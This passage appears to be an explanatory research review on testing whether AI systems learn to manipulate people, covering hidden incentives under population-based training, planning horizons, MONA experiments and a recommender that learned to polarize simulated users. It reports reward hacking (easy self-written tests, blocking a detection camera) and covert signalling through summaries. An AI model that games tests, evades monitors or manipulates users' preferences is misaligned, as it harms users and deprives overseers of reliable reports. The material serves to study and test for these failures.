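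Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the loss at the current step, which on average pulls $\hat y_2$ towards 0. A high $\hat y_2$ reduces the loss on a different number one step later, so the gradient doesn't include that benefit. Learners trained this way passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. Every $T$ steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In this experiment, it ranked learners by their loss at the last of the $T$ steps. If a learner's $\hat y_2$ happened to be above 0.5 one step earlier, its loss tends to be lower, so PBT is more likely to copy it. In large populations, this selection often pushed $\hat y_2$ above 0.5, although each learner's own algorithm was as short-sighted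 as before.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent trains with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, so it should consider only the current reward and defect. Cooperation is the failure here because, like flattery, it gives up reward now for a better position later.

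The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The agent learns it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when reward follows. Without PBT, the agents almost always defected and passed the test. With PBT, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the interval $T$ was short. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give PBT more opportunities to copy it.

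Cooperation persisted at $T = 1$, even though PBT then judges each agent on a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. Agent 1 switches to defecting, earns 1/2 because it cooperated the step before, and PBT copies it over agent 2. At the next step agent 2 also earns 1/2, but agent 1 earns −1/2 because it has already defected once. The reward table implies that both defectors earn −1/2 at the step after that, while the other three still earn 0. PBT then replaces the defectors, and within a few steps all five agents cooperate again. Selection favours cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated the step before, which raises its current reward.

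To separate this effect from ordinary planning ahead, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusts the policy to increase total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop. Because an agent tends to repeat its previous action, its estimates mostly reflect defecting after a defection, worth −1/2, and cooperating after cooperation, worth 0. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would instead average 0 and cooperating −1/2.

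In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating most of the time, and this behavior persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. It happened only when the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad experience with defection; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. This contrived setup is weak evidence of how often Q-learning fails in practice, but it shows that a developer can set the discount to 0 and still get an agent that gives up immediate reward for later reward.

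### Readers whose interests drift

The same researchers built a simple news recommender to see whether the effect extends beyond the unit tests. It has 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. Each reader type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such readers visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts an article of type $\hat y$ at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The recommender trains to predict the click. Then the reader changes:

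$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2$$

Readers who like the top article come back more often, and they become more interested in whatever they see at the top. The environment then rescales that reader type's interests to a constant overall size, so interest in the other topics falls. In the main experiments, $\alpha_1$ was 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ was 0.003.

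The recommender can become more accurate by learning what readers like, but also by narrowing their interests or filling the site with the readers it predicts best. Only narrowing their interests changes anyone's human state, and the mix of readers can change without any individual changing.

Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without PBT, over 20 trials. Every 10 steps, PBT copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate ones and did nothing else. With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site.

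Part of this difference could reflect better learning, since an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and with more change when it was above 60%. A tester who stopped while accuracy was still below 60% would have concluded that PBT was the safer method. The pattern also depended on the environment. It held when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

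Readers also drifted without PBT, because the update rule makes them drift regardless of the recommender's objective. Hiding an incentive removes a reason for the system to influence people without adding a reason to avoid changing them.

### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping. They run $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperation no longer raises a learner's score relative to its competitors.

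In both unit tests this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with $T = 1$, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed.

In the news environment, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the speed or extent of the drift under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies start with the same readers and then diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another.

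*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports a rerun of the news simulation with 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps. Context swapping at first slowed learning and reduced the drift in preferences, so a short run would have made it look successful. Later it improved accuracy, and the drift ended up larger. According to the paper, swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because learners return to the same environments, where they can still benefit from earlier changes. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

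### When a longer horizon makes influence pay

Krueger and colleagues favour short planning horizons, while others have suggested that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by describing three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a recommender needs 20 steps to build a habit, a system that trains on 10-step episodes can never complete the plan, so it can't learn that the plan increases reward. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as in Bob's case. But it can also include later losses from influence, which may outweigh the gains.

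As mentioned earlier, real-time scoring rewards influence over a long enough horizon if the changed person's average rating can beat the best average available without the change. This is Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1, and it applies to what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP. The person starts in a natural state $\theta_{\text{nat}}$ and can move to only one other, $\theta_{\text{inf}}$. Nothing happens by chance, and the person changes only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a particular state that it can reach. The change is permanent. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average reward per step, under real-time scoring, for an AI that follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and human state $\theta$:

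$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Let $s'$ be the state just after the influence action, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never influence the person. Theorem 1 says that if the DR-MDP is finite and some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{inf}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{nat}}) > \epsilon$$

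for a positive $\epsilon$, then real-time scoring creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

In the proof, the influencing policy takes a certain number of steps to reach the right state and take the influence action, and it can lose only a limited amount of reward during those steps. Afterwards, it gains more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, so its accumulated lead eventually exceeds that loss.

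The flattered overseer meets the conditions if her higher ratings never wear off, with a gap of $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. Bob doesn't meet them, because he returns to his natural state when the AI does nothing. Influencing him still earns the AI more reward over a long horizon, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an incentive to influence.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be. If flattery raised the overseer's ratings from just 0.6 to 0.606, it would yield more total reward than honest work only in episodes of 102 steps or more. A tester who used 100-step episodes would see honest work even from a perfect optimiser.

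### Clickbait and incentives that come and go

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. For illustration, suppose a trusting user rates news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After seeing any clickbait, she permanently rates news at 2 and clickbait at 1.

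With a horizon of 1, the recommender shows clickbait because clickbait earns 8 and news earns 5. If it keeps choosing this way for ten steps, it earns 8 once and then 2 nine times, for a total of 26. Showing news at every step would earn 50. With a horizon of 2, it starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns $5 + 8 = 13$, while starting with clickbait earns at most $8 + 2 = 10$.

The recommender's next choice depends on what "horizon" means. If the episode ends after two steps, the recommender shows clickbait in the last one. The user's disappointment comes after the episode, so neither the reward nor the tester's measurements capture it. If the recommender instead plans two steps ahead but replans at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and always shows news. A tester therefore has to distinguish the length of the episode from the depth of planning.

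Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted, which a recommender with a horizon of 1 could not plan, so the change could replace clickbait with addiction.

Even a single kind of influence can increase the AI's total reward over medium horizons but not over short or long ones. In one example from the paper's appendix, the AI decides at the first step whether to influence the person and can't change course. Without influence, it earns 1 per step. With influence, it earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and the reward keeps falling by 1 each step.

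| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal at horizons 6 through 15, so a tester who tried only horizons 5 and 20 would miss it. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but no even one. They consider such repeated switching very unlikely in practice, but the example shows that a pass at one horizon does not guarantee a pass at the next.

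### Short-sighted training on far-sighted rewards

A system that optimises only its next action can still learn long-term strategies if the quantity it optimises includes future outcomes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The recommender considers only one choice at a time, but the length of the session also depends on what it recommends later.

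The developers deploy the recommender, record how long sessions last, retrain the predictor on these records, and deploy it again. In each round, the predictor estimates the long-term value of every choice under the current policy, and the recommender then switches to the choices with the highest values. This is policy iteration, a standard way of solving long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the same policy that reinforcement learning over whole sessions would find. Carroll and colleagues add that real systems have noisier predictions, changing users and further filters, and that nobody has yet measured how much these weaken the effect.

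The flattering assistant shows why this matters for a test. If its training labels are ratings for the current step, flattery gets 0 and honest work gets 0.6. If the labels are total approval over the next ten steps, and the assistant does honest work after the first step in either case, flattery gets 8.1 and honest work gets 6.0. With both kinds of label, the assistant picks the action with the highest predicted label.

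*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system optimises one step at a time, and an overseer adds a reward for actions that she expects to be useful later. Her forecast must not depend on the action's actual results. In a two-step experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on a separate, better set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

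Another experiment varied the horizon. An agent in a gridworld was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, which let it push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents with a horizon of 1 and accurate forecasts didn't block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the forecasts noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. An agent with a short horizon may therefore leave the camera unblocked because it can't do the task.

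In a simulated loan office, a model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision in this artificial data, and under ordinary reinforcement learning the model learned to signal it through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, but the signalling returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a predicted outcome, the decision that a frozen copy of a model would make, even though each step was still optimised separately.

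None of these environments includes a person whose preferences can change, so they provide evidence about horizons and training signals but don't show how readily a system would manipulate someone. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't prevent failures that need only one step. For example, a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear gets its reward immediately. A system trained with MONA also still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action.

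### What a tester has to vary

Before interpreting a null result, a tester needs to know that the incentive was present. In a small simulation, she can calculate the best policy at every horizon up to the longest one the deployed system might face. This would expose the incentive that exists only between 6 and 15 steps. She should repeat the calculation for both meanings of horizon. She should also keep observing the simulated person after the episode ends, to see the effect of clickbait shown just before the end.

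She also needs a positive control, a learner that she expects to fail. If a far-sighted algorithm trained in the same environment influences the simulated person, then the environment allows the behaviour and a system can feasibly learn it. If the control never influences anyone, the tested system's good record is uninformative. Krueger and colleagues' reward table provides a further control. By changing one parameter, they could make cooperation leave immediate reward unchanged or increase it, which helps to distinguish a real preference for future reward from random behaviour.

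The training procedure in the test has to include the outer loops that the developers will use, such as PBT and retraining on data from earlier deployments. Choosing among finished models may also count as an outer loop. In the news simulation, PBT only copied the most accurate recommenders, so a company that trains 20 recommenders and releases the one with the highest engagement applies a weak form of the same selection. A test of one recommender, trained once, would miss the effect of that selection.

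Training also has to last long enough for the incentive to show. In the news simulation, the extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. In the loan experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning first found a way of signalling that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later found a better one that needed both steps. A tester can train the system for at least as long as the positive control took to discover influence, then check whether more training changes the result.

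Even a thorough search over horizons and training procedures doesn't cover everything a language model might do. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning doesn't reward if other training has given it a character inclined to do so. A model could therefore be able and inclined to plan over many steps before a one-step test begins, and the horizon used in its latest round of training would not limit how it behaves with a person.

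## User tampering in simulated recommender systems

A manipulation test needs a person whose opinions can change, a horizon long enough for that change to increase the learner's reward, and a learner that can connect a click with a much earlier recommendation. A news recommender that learns from clicks over a long session meets all three requirements. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021, revised for publication in 2023) use the term user tampering for when a recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to earn more engagement later. The paper contains a causal model, two definitions and a small simulation. The simulated recommender maximises clicks over 30 recommendations, whereas the one in Krueger and colleagues' news environment, where readers could also change, trained only to predict the next click.

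### From recommendation to preference to click

The problem can be modeled simply as an ordinary MDP. The state $S_t$ is a record of how the user has responded to recent recommendations, perhaps with details such as the time of day. The action $A_t$ is an article, with features such as its topic and political stance. The reward $R_t$ depends on whether the user clicked, which the system computes by comparing the records before and after the recommendation. A causal diagram of this model, with arrows from each variable to those it affects, has no variable for the user's preferences. The old record and the article affect the new record, and the two records determine the reward.

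This model is incomplete, as an example with two students shows. Both have just opened accounts and clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so their records are identical. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and the other student clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click on it, but nothing in their records or the article explains the difference.

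Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore add a hidden variable, $\theta_t$, for the user's preferences, opinions and interests. An arrow runs from $\theta_t$ to the next record, because preferences affect clicks. Another runs from the previous recommendation to $\theta_t$, because what people read affects what they want. They claim that this second effect exists, but don't claim to know how strong it is. The designer can't remove the first arrow by leaving clicks out of the record, because a recommender without clicks can't learn which recommendations work.

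The reward can now depend on a recommendation in two ways. In the intended one, the user likes an article and clicks on it. The other runs through the user's preferences:

$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}$$

A recommendation changes what the user wants, which affects whether they click on the next article. It also affects clicks many steps later through longer causal paths.

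### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

A path like this means that the recommender's choice can affect its reward by affecting the user's preferences, $\theta$. The causal literature calls this an instrumental control incentive on $\theta$. The recommender has an instrumental goal only if it can also change the preferences in a particular direction and doing so raises its expected reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at any step.

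This is narrower than an influence incentive in a DR-MDP, because it leaves out changes in the user that bring the recommender no gain.

Learnable tampering may still never happen, because a learner can miss the opportunity. The second definition therefore concerns the policy that the system has actually learned, $\pi$. It compares this policy with $\pi'$, the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if, for some state $s$,

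$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$$

The second world has a fixed user as the control. Comparing the two policies isolates what the learner does differently when it can change the user.

The definition also covers behaviour that few people would call tampering. In the earlier clickbait example, a recommender with a long enough horizon shows ordinary news because clickbait would leave the user disillusioned. If clickbait couldn't change her, the same algorithm would show it at every step. The two policies differ, so a recommender that preserves her trust counts as exploiting user tampering. A tester who finds such a difference still has to check what the recommender did to the user.

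Chance can also produce a difference. Two training runs may settle on different sources when both are equally good, and the definition requires the policies to differ in only one state, even one the recommender rarely reaches. A practical test would need several runs in each world and a measure of how often the policies differ.

### Five users and thirty recommendations

The simulation has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. The user's hidden state consists of three probabilities, one for clicking on an article from each source. The recommender observes only how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked.

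The last column of the table gives the expected number of clicks if the user's preferences never change and the recommender always shows the user's favourite source.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source | Clicks from the favourite source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 12 |
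| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 12 |

A user counts as left-wing if they start with a higher click probability for the left-wing source than for either of the others. Whenever the recommender shows such a user a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises:

$$\theta^L_{t+1} = \min(p\,\theta^L_t,\; 0.75)$$

The polarization factor $p$ is a random number with a mean above 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Users react even if they don't click on the opposing article. The rule doesn't lower any click probability, and its effect is permanent.

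Evans and Kasirzadeh based the rule on studies in which people who saw many posts from the other political side became more polarized. They set the limit at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic, but the formula in their appendix uses 1.0.

To see how much the recommender can gain, suppose that $p$ is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that it is dealing with the strong-left user. It first shows $k$ right-wing articles and then only left-wing ones. The expected number of clicks is

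$$0.1k + (30-k)\,\min(0.4 \times 1.1^k,\; 0.75)$$

For a fixed user, the click probability for left-wing articles stays at 0.4.

| Right-wing articles shown first | Later probability of a click on a left-wing article | Expected clicks, polarizable user | Expected clicks, fixed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 16.6 | 10.5 |
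| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 | 9.0 |

With a fixed user, each right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks with no later gain. If the user can be polarized, showing seven is best and raises total clicks by half. A moderate-left user justifies showing even more. Ten right-wing articles move that user from 0.3 to the limit and raise the expected total from 9 clicks to 16.

The incentive depends on both the episode length and the factor $p$. When $p$ is 1.1, the recommender gains from polarizing the strong-left user only in episodes of nine or more recommendations. Over 30 recommendations, it gains whenever $p$ is above about 1.026, meaning that an opposing article has to raise the user's click probability by only about 2.6%.

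### The strategy that the recommender learned

The recommender used the original, tabular form of Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each source in each state. With 30 recommendations and three sources, there are nearly two million possible records of recommendations and clicks. Each training episode used one of the five users, chosen at random. After training, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. They plotted how often the recommender chose each source at each step and how many clicks it had collected by then.

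The recommender learned to tamper with every user except the centrist. The tampering is clearest with the two left-wing users. In the first quarter of the episode, the recommender mostly shows left-wing and centrist articles, and the users' clicks reveal which kind of user it has. In the second quarter, it mostly shows right-wing articles, even though these users seldom click on them. For the rest of the episode, it mostly shows left-wing articles, which the polarized users now click on much more often.

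The first phase is necessary because the recommender can't observe which user it has and must begin every episode the same way. This phase also reduces the gain from tampering. If, with $p$ still at 1.1, the recommender shows the strong-left user four left-wing and four centrist articles, then seven right-wing articles, then 15 left-wing ones, it gets an average of about 14 clicks. If it skips the right-wing articles and shows left-wing ones from the ninth step on, it gets an average of 10.8.

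The polarization rule applies only to users who start out left-wing or right-wing, so nothing the recommender shows can change the centrist's preferences. The experiment therefore contains one fixed user, but the centrist isn't a full control because they also start with different preferences from the others.

Evans and Kasirzadeh then tested the trained recommender on four simulated users that were not used in training. Two were more extreme than any training user, with a probability of 0.5 for their own side and 0.05 for each of the other sources. The other two preferred one side but liked the opposite side better than the centre, with 0.35 for their own side, 0.2 for the opposite side and 0.05 for the centrist source. The same three phases appeared. But these users polarize by the same rule as the training users, so the result extends to new starting preferences but not to people who react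 differently.

### How much the simulation supports

Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the polarization rule themselves, and under it, tampering increases the recommender's reward. Their simulated users never close the app after a run of articles they dislike, and never grow more sympathetic to the other side. The researchers say they wanted an environment for testing whether a recommender would exploit polarization, and that they greatly simplified how people polarize. The finding is therefore conditional. If opposing articles make people click more on their own side's articles, and the recommender is rewarded for clicks over a long session, a capable system can learn to polarize users without being told to.

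Its score doesn't show this. Similar reward went to a crude baseline that recommends sources at random for the first third of the episode and then always shows the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline also polarizes users, so the similar scores don't imply that tampering barely increases reward. Its ten random recommendations to a strong-left user include on average 3.3 right-wing articles. With $p$ at 1.1, these raise the user's click probability from 0.4 to about 0.56 on average. If the baseline then picks the left-wing source, the expected number of clicks is about 13.3, compared with 14 from deliberate tampering in the earlier calculation and 10 for the baseline with a fixed user.

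The baseline has no instrumental goal to polarize the user, but it still changes the user's preferences and benefits from the change. A tester who compared only rewards would find no difference between the two systems, and measuring only the change in preferences would show influence in both. The tester would also need the sequence of recommendations to see that influence was a goal of only one system.

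A direct test of the second definition would train the same learner with $p$ set to 1, so that opposing articles had no effect. Evans and Kasirzadeh discuss this comparison only as a hypothetical and report no such training run. In this environment, reasoning can largely replace the run. Once the clicks have identified a left-wing user with fixed preferences, showing another right-wing article earns 0.3 fewer clicks from the strong-left user, or 0.2 fewer from the moderate, and has no later benefit. A good policy wouldn't show such articles for a quarter of the episode. In a larger simulation, where nobody can work out the best policy by hand, the tester would have to do the training run with $p$ set to 1.

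Commercial recommenders that use reinforcement learning mostly rely on deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the tabular version because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas a deep version might settle on a safe policy even when tampering would earn more reward. Their learner therefore serves as a positive control, but their experiment doesn't show how readily a commercial system would find the same strategy. Evans and Kasirzadeh suggest trying deep Q-learning, longer episodes, more sources, and users whose preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

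Results from live systems don't settle whether recommenders change their users either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a reinforcement-learning recommender that YouTube tested on real users. One change to the algorithm raised watch time by 0.85%, and another nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the historically top ranks. The designers assumed that recommendations affect the user's later state, but according to the survey they never isolated this effect, so the gains might come entirely from choosing better videos.

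### Why user tampering is not reward tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that user tampering has a different causal structure from reward-function tampering, and that most of the remedies researchers have proposed for reward-function tampering therefore don't carry over. The two problems might look alike because a user's clicks decide whether a recommendation earns reward, so changing the user can seem like changing the reward function.

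In reward-function tampering, the reward depends on a hidden parameter with a correct value, $\theta_*$, that the agent's actions don't affect. The agent receives $R(S_t; \theta_t)$ instead of $R(S_t; \theta_*)$, where $\theta_t$ is its estimate of the parameter, so it can gain by corrupting the estimate. Suppose a cleaning robot learns from its owner's instructions how much she values a clean kitchen. It would tamper with its reward function if it influenced her instructions so that its learned reward for an easier job increased, while what she wanted stayed the same.

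A recommender's reward function doesn't change when the recommender polarizes a user. A click earns 1 before and after. The user is part of the environment, and the recommender changes how likely that user is to click. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this transition tampering. The recommender also isn't misestimating some correct value, because the polarized user really is more likely to click.

Three of the proposed remedies require the true hidden parameter at one step to have no effect on the next state. In a recommender, a user's preferences would then have no effect on the record of clicks, and the recommender would have nothing to learn from. A fourth remedy avoids this requirement by modelling the user's preferences at the start and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Like initial scoring, it risks locking in old preferences, so the designer would have to decide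 how to update the model when a user's interests change for reasons other than the recommender's influence.

The 2021 version of the paper concludes that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable, because only a reward unrelated to engagement would remove the opportunity to tamper. It also suggests a compromise that combines several models, in which reinforcement learning serves the interests of content creators or society and a model without it represents the user. This would protect the user only if the user's model were trained on labels that covered just the current recommendation, unlike YouTube's watch-time predictor.

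### Recommender simulators in 2025 and 2026

Newer simulators replace the three click probabilities with a language model that plays the user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed recommenders built around language-model agents and found about 30 papers from 2024 and about 90 from 2025. The share that used agents as simulators rose from 13.3% to 24.7%. These simulators typically turn a real person's past ratings or purchases into a written profile and add a memory of what has happened since. Whether a recommender can influence the simulated person depends on what happens to the profile and memory during the run.

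One design keeps the simulated users fixed while the recommender trains. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a short-video platform's logs to simulate how a user with a given history would respond to a new item. A smaller model then learned to recommend by proposing eight items for each history, and the simulator predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for each item. Li and colleagues observe that showing an item to a real person changes that person's state, which makes it hard to compare alternatives fairly. Their method avoids this by evaluating all eight items against the same history.

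This is a sensible way to find out which item a user would like best. But no recommendation affects a later user and the reward covers a single step, so training leaves out the second arrow in the causal diagram. The recommender therefore can't learn to tamper, regardless of how real users would have responded.

The simulator's weights never change, but its predictions depend on the history it receives, so it isn't a fixed human model. When Li and colleagues changed a user's five-star ratings in a favourite category to one star, the predicted interest in similar items fell sharply. They also ran recommenders against the simulator for ten turns and compared cumulative reward, and their method scored highest. As with the clicks in the political simulation, a higher total could mean that the recommender found better items or that it made the user easier to please. The researchers say that the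 experiment measures consistency with the simulator, not real long-term satisfaction, and warn that others could use simulated rewards to optimise for addictive behaviour.

Other simulators let the user change during the run. According to Lin and colleagues, some let the experimenter set how quickly a simulated user's memories fade, which makes interests drift faster or slower. Drift in such a run therefore isn't necessarily an effect of the recommender. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes another simulator, DyTA4Rec, that updates the user's profile to capture changing behaviour, and notes that work of this kind mainly simulates responses to evaluate or train recommenders.

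Among recent simulators, RecLoop comes closest to the set-up that a tampering test needs. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built it for *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, to study how recommendations narrow over time. In each of 15 cycles, about 4,900 simulated shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys each picked one item from a list of five, and the recommender then retrained on their choices. Every fifth cycle, a language model rewrote each shopper's profile based on everything they had chosen, while keeping the original profile as an anchor. Recommendations could therefore change shoppers' later preferences by determining which items they could choose.

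Yang and colleagues measured the lists rather than the shoppers: how many product categories each list covered, how much different shoppers' lists overlapped, and how much of the catalogue the system showed to anyone. Two older recommenders generally narrowed more than two newer ones that generate items as sequences of codes. By the last cycle for office products, for example, the average overlap between two shoppers' lists was 0.223 for one older system and 0.064 for one newer system, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

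A recommender that retrains on its own results can narrow a shopper's list even if the shopper's preferences stay the same. A shopper might also develop a new taste while the lists stay as varied as before. To measure the two effects separately, a tester could compare each shopper's original and final profiles, which RecLoop stores, then repeat the run with the profiles and memories frozen. The frozen run would show how much narrowing comes from retraining alone, and it would supply the control condition in Evans and Kasirzadeh's second definition.

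RecLoop's shoppers also have to pick one of the five items on every list, even when they like none of them, and the next profile update treats the pick as evidence of taste. Some of the measured change would therefore come from this forced choice, which real shoppers don't face.

The usual checks on these simulators favour those that match users' past behaviour. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) tests whether simulated users recover the preferences in a person's earlier behaviour and predict their ratings. *Self-EvolveRec* (2026) checks whether the interests attributed to a user are supported by that user's history. A taste that a recommender had just created would count as an error because the history would not support it. *Mirroring Users* (2025) adds simulated feedback to a recommender's training data and judges the simulator by whether the recommender then ranks items better. A simulator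 could pass all of these checks even if no recommendation could change its users' preferences.

Lin and colleagues list further measures of validity, including overall similarity to real behaviour and consistency of ratings and clicks. Only one, the correlation between simulated and real treatment effects, tests whether simulated people respond to an intervention as real people do. They also warn that an agent trained against a simulator may exploit its quirks, and that small errors in a simulated user's responses can accumulate over a long run.

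One such quirk could easily be mistaken for a change in preferences. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, whose prompts describe both what a user likes and how active the user is. Activity should affect only how long the user keeps browsing. When they raised it from low to high without changing the tastes, the simulated users began to accept items that didn't fit those tastes. In Agent4Rec with film data, the average satisfaction score rose from 3.18 to 7.44. It still rose from 3.06 to 6.51 when nine out of ten items came from the bottom of the recommender's ranking.

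Real users in the film data showed the opposite tendency, with more active people giving lower ratings on average. The apparent shift in taste therefore came from a word in the prompt, not from anything the recommender did. A tester using these simulators to measure user tampering would have to hold activity constant, or she might mistake this artefact for the recommender's influence.

Kim and colleagues propose to fix the fault with a personal standard calculated from the categories a user has previously chosen. The simulator labels each page as above, near or below this standard, and the user leaves after two poor pages in a row, however active they are. This keeps the activity setting from overriding the user's tastes. Because the standard depends only on the user's past choices, no recommendation during the run can change what the user regards as a good page.

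## Freezing the human in the objective instead of in the test

A fixed model of a human hides manipulation when it is part of a test, but several researchers propose putting one in the AI's objective as a remedy. The real person can still change, but developers score the AI as if it had not changed them, so it gains less from changing people.

The flattering assistant shows why the two uses differ. Suppose its developers can count either the overseer's actual ratings or the ratings she would have given if nobody had flattered her. The table gives the total scores over four steps for an assistant that works honestly throughout and for one that flatters her in the first step and then works honestly.

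| What the objective counts | Fixed overseer | Influenceable overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual ratings | Honest 2.4, flattery 1.8 | Honest 2.4, flattery 2.7 |
| The ratings of an unflattered overseer | Honest 2.4, flattery 1.8 | Honest 2.4, flattery 1.8 |

Both objectives give the same scores when the overseer is fixed, so a test with that overseer can't show whether the remedy has any effect. When the AI can influence the overseer, flattery raises the score only under the objective that counts her actual ratings. Developers who want evidence for the remedy therefore have to test it with an overseer the AI can influence.

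Developers also need to know how an overseer would have rated the work without being flattered. They can calculate this in a simulator, but with real people they have to estimate it.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The simplest version is the remedy mentioned earlier, which rewards a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, who proposed it in *Agent Incentives* (2021), require the model to predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier recommendations.

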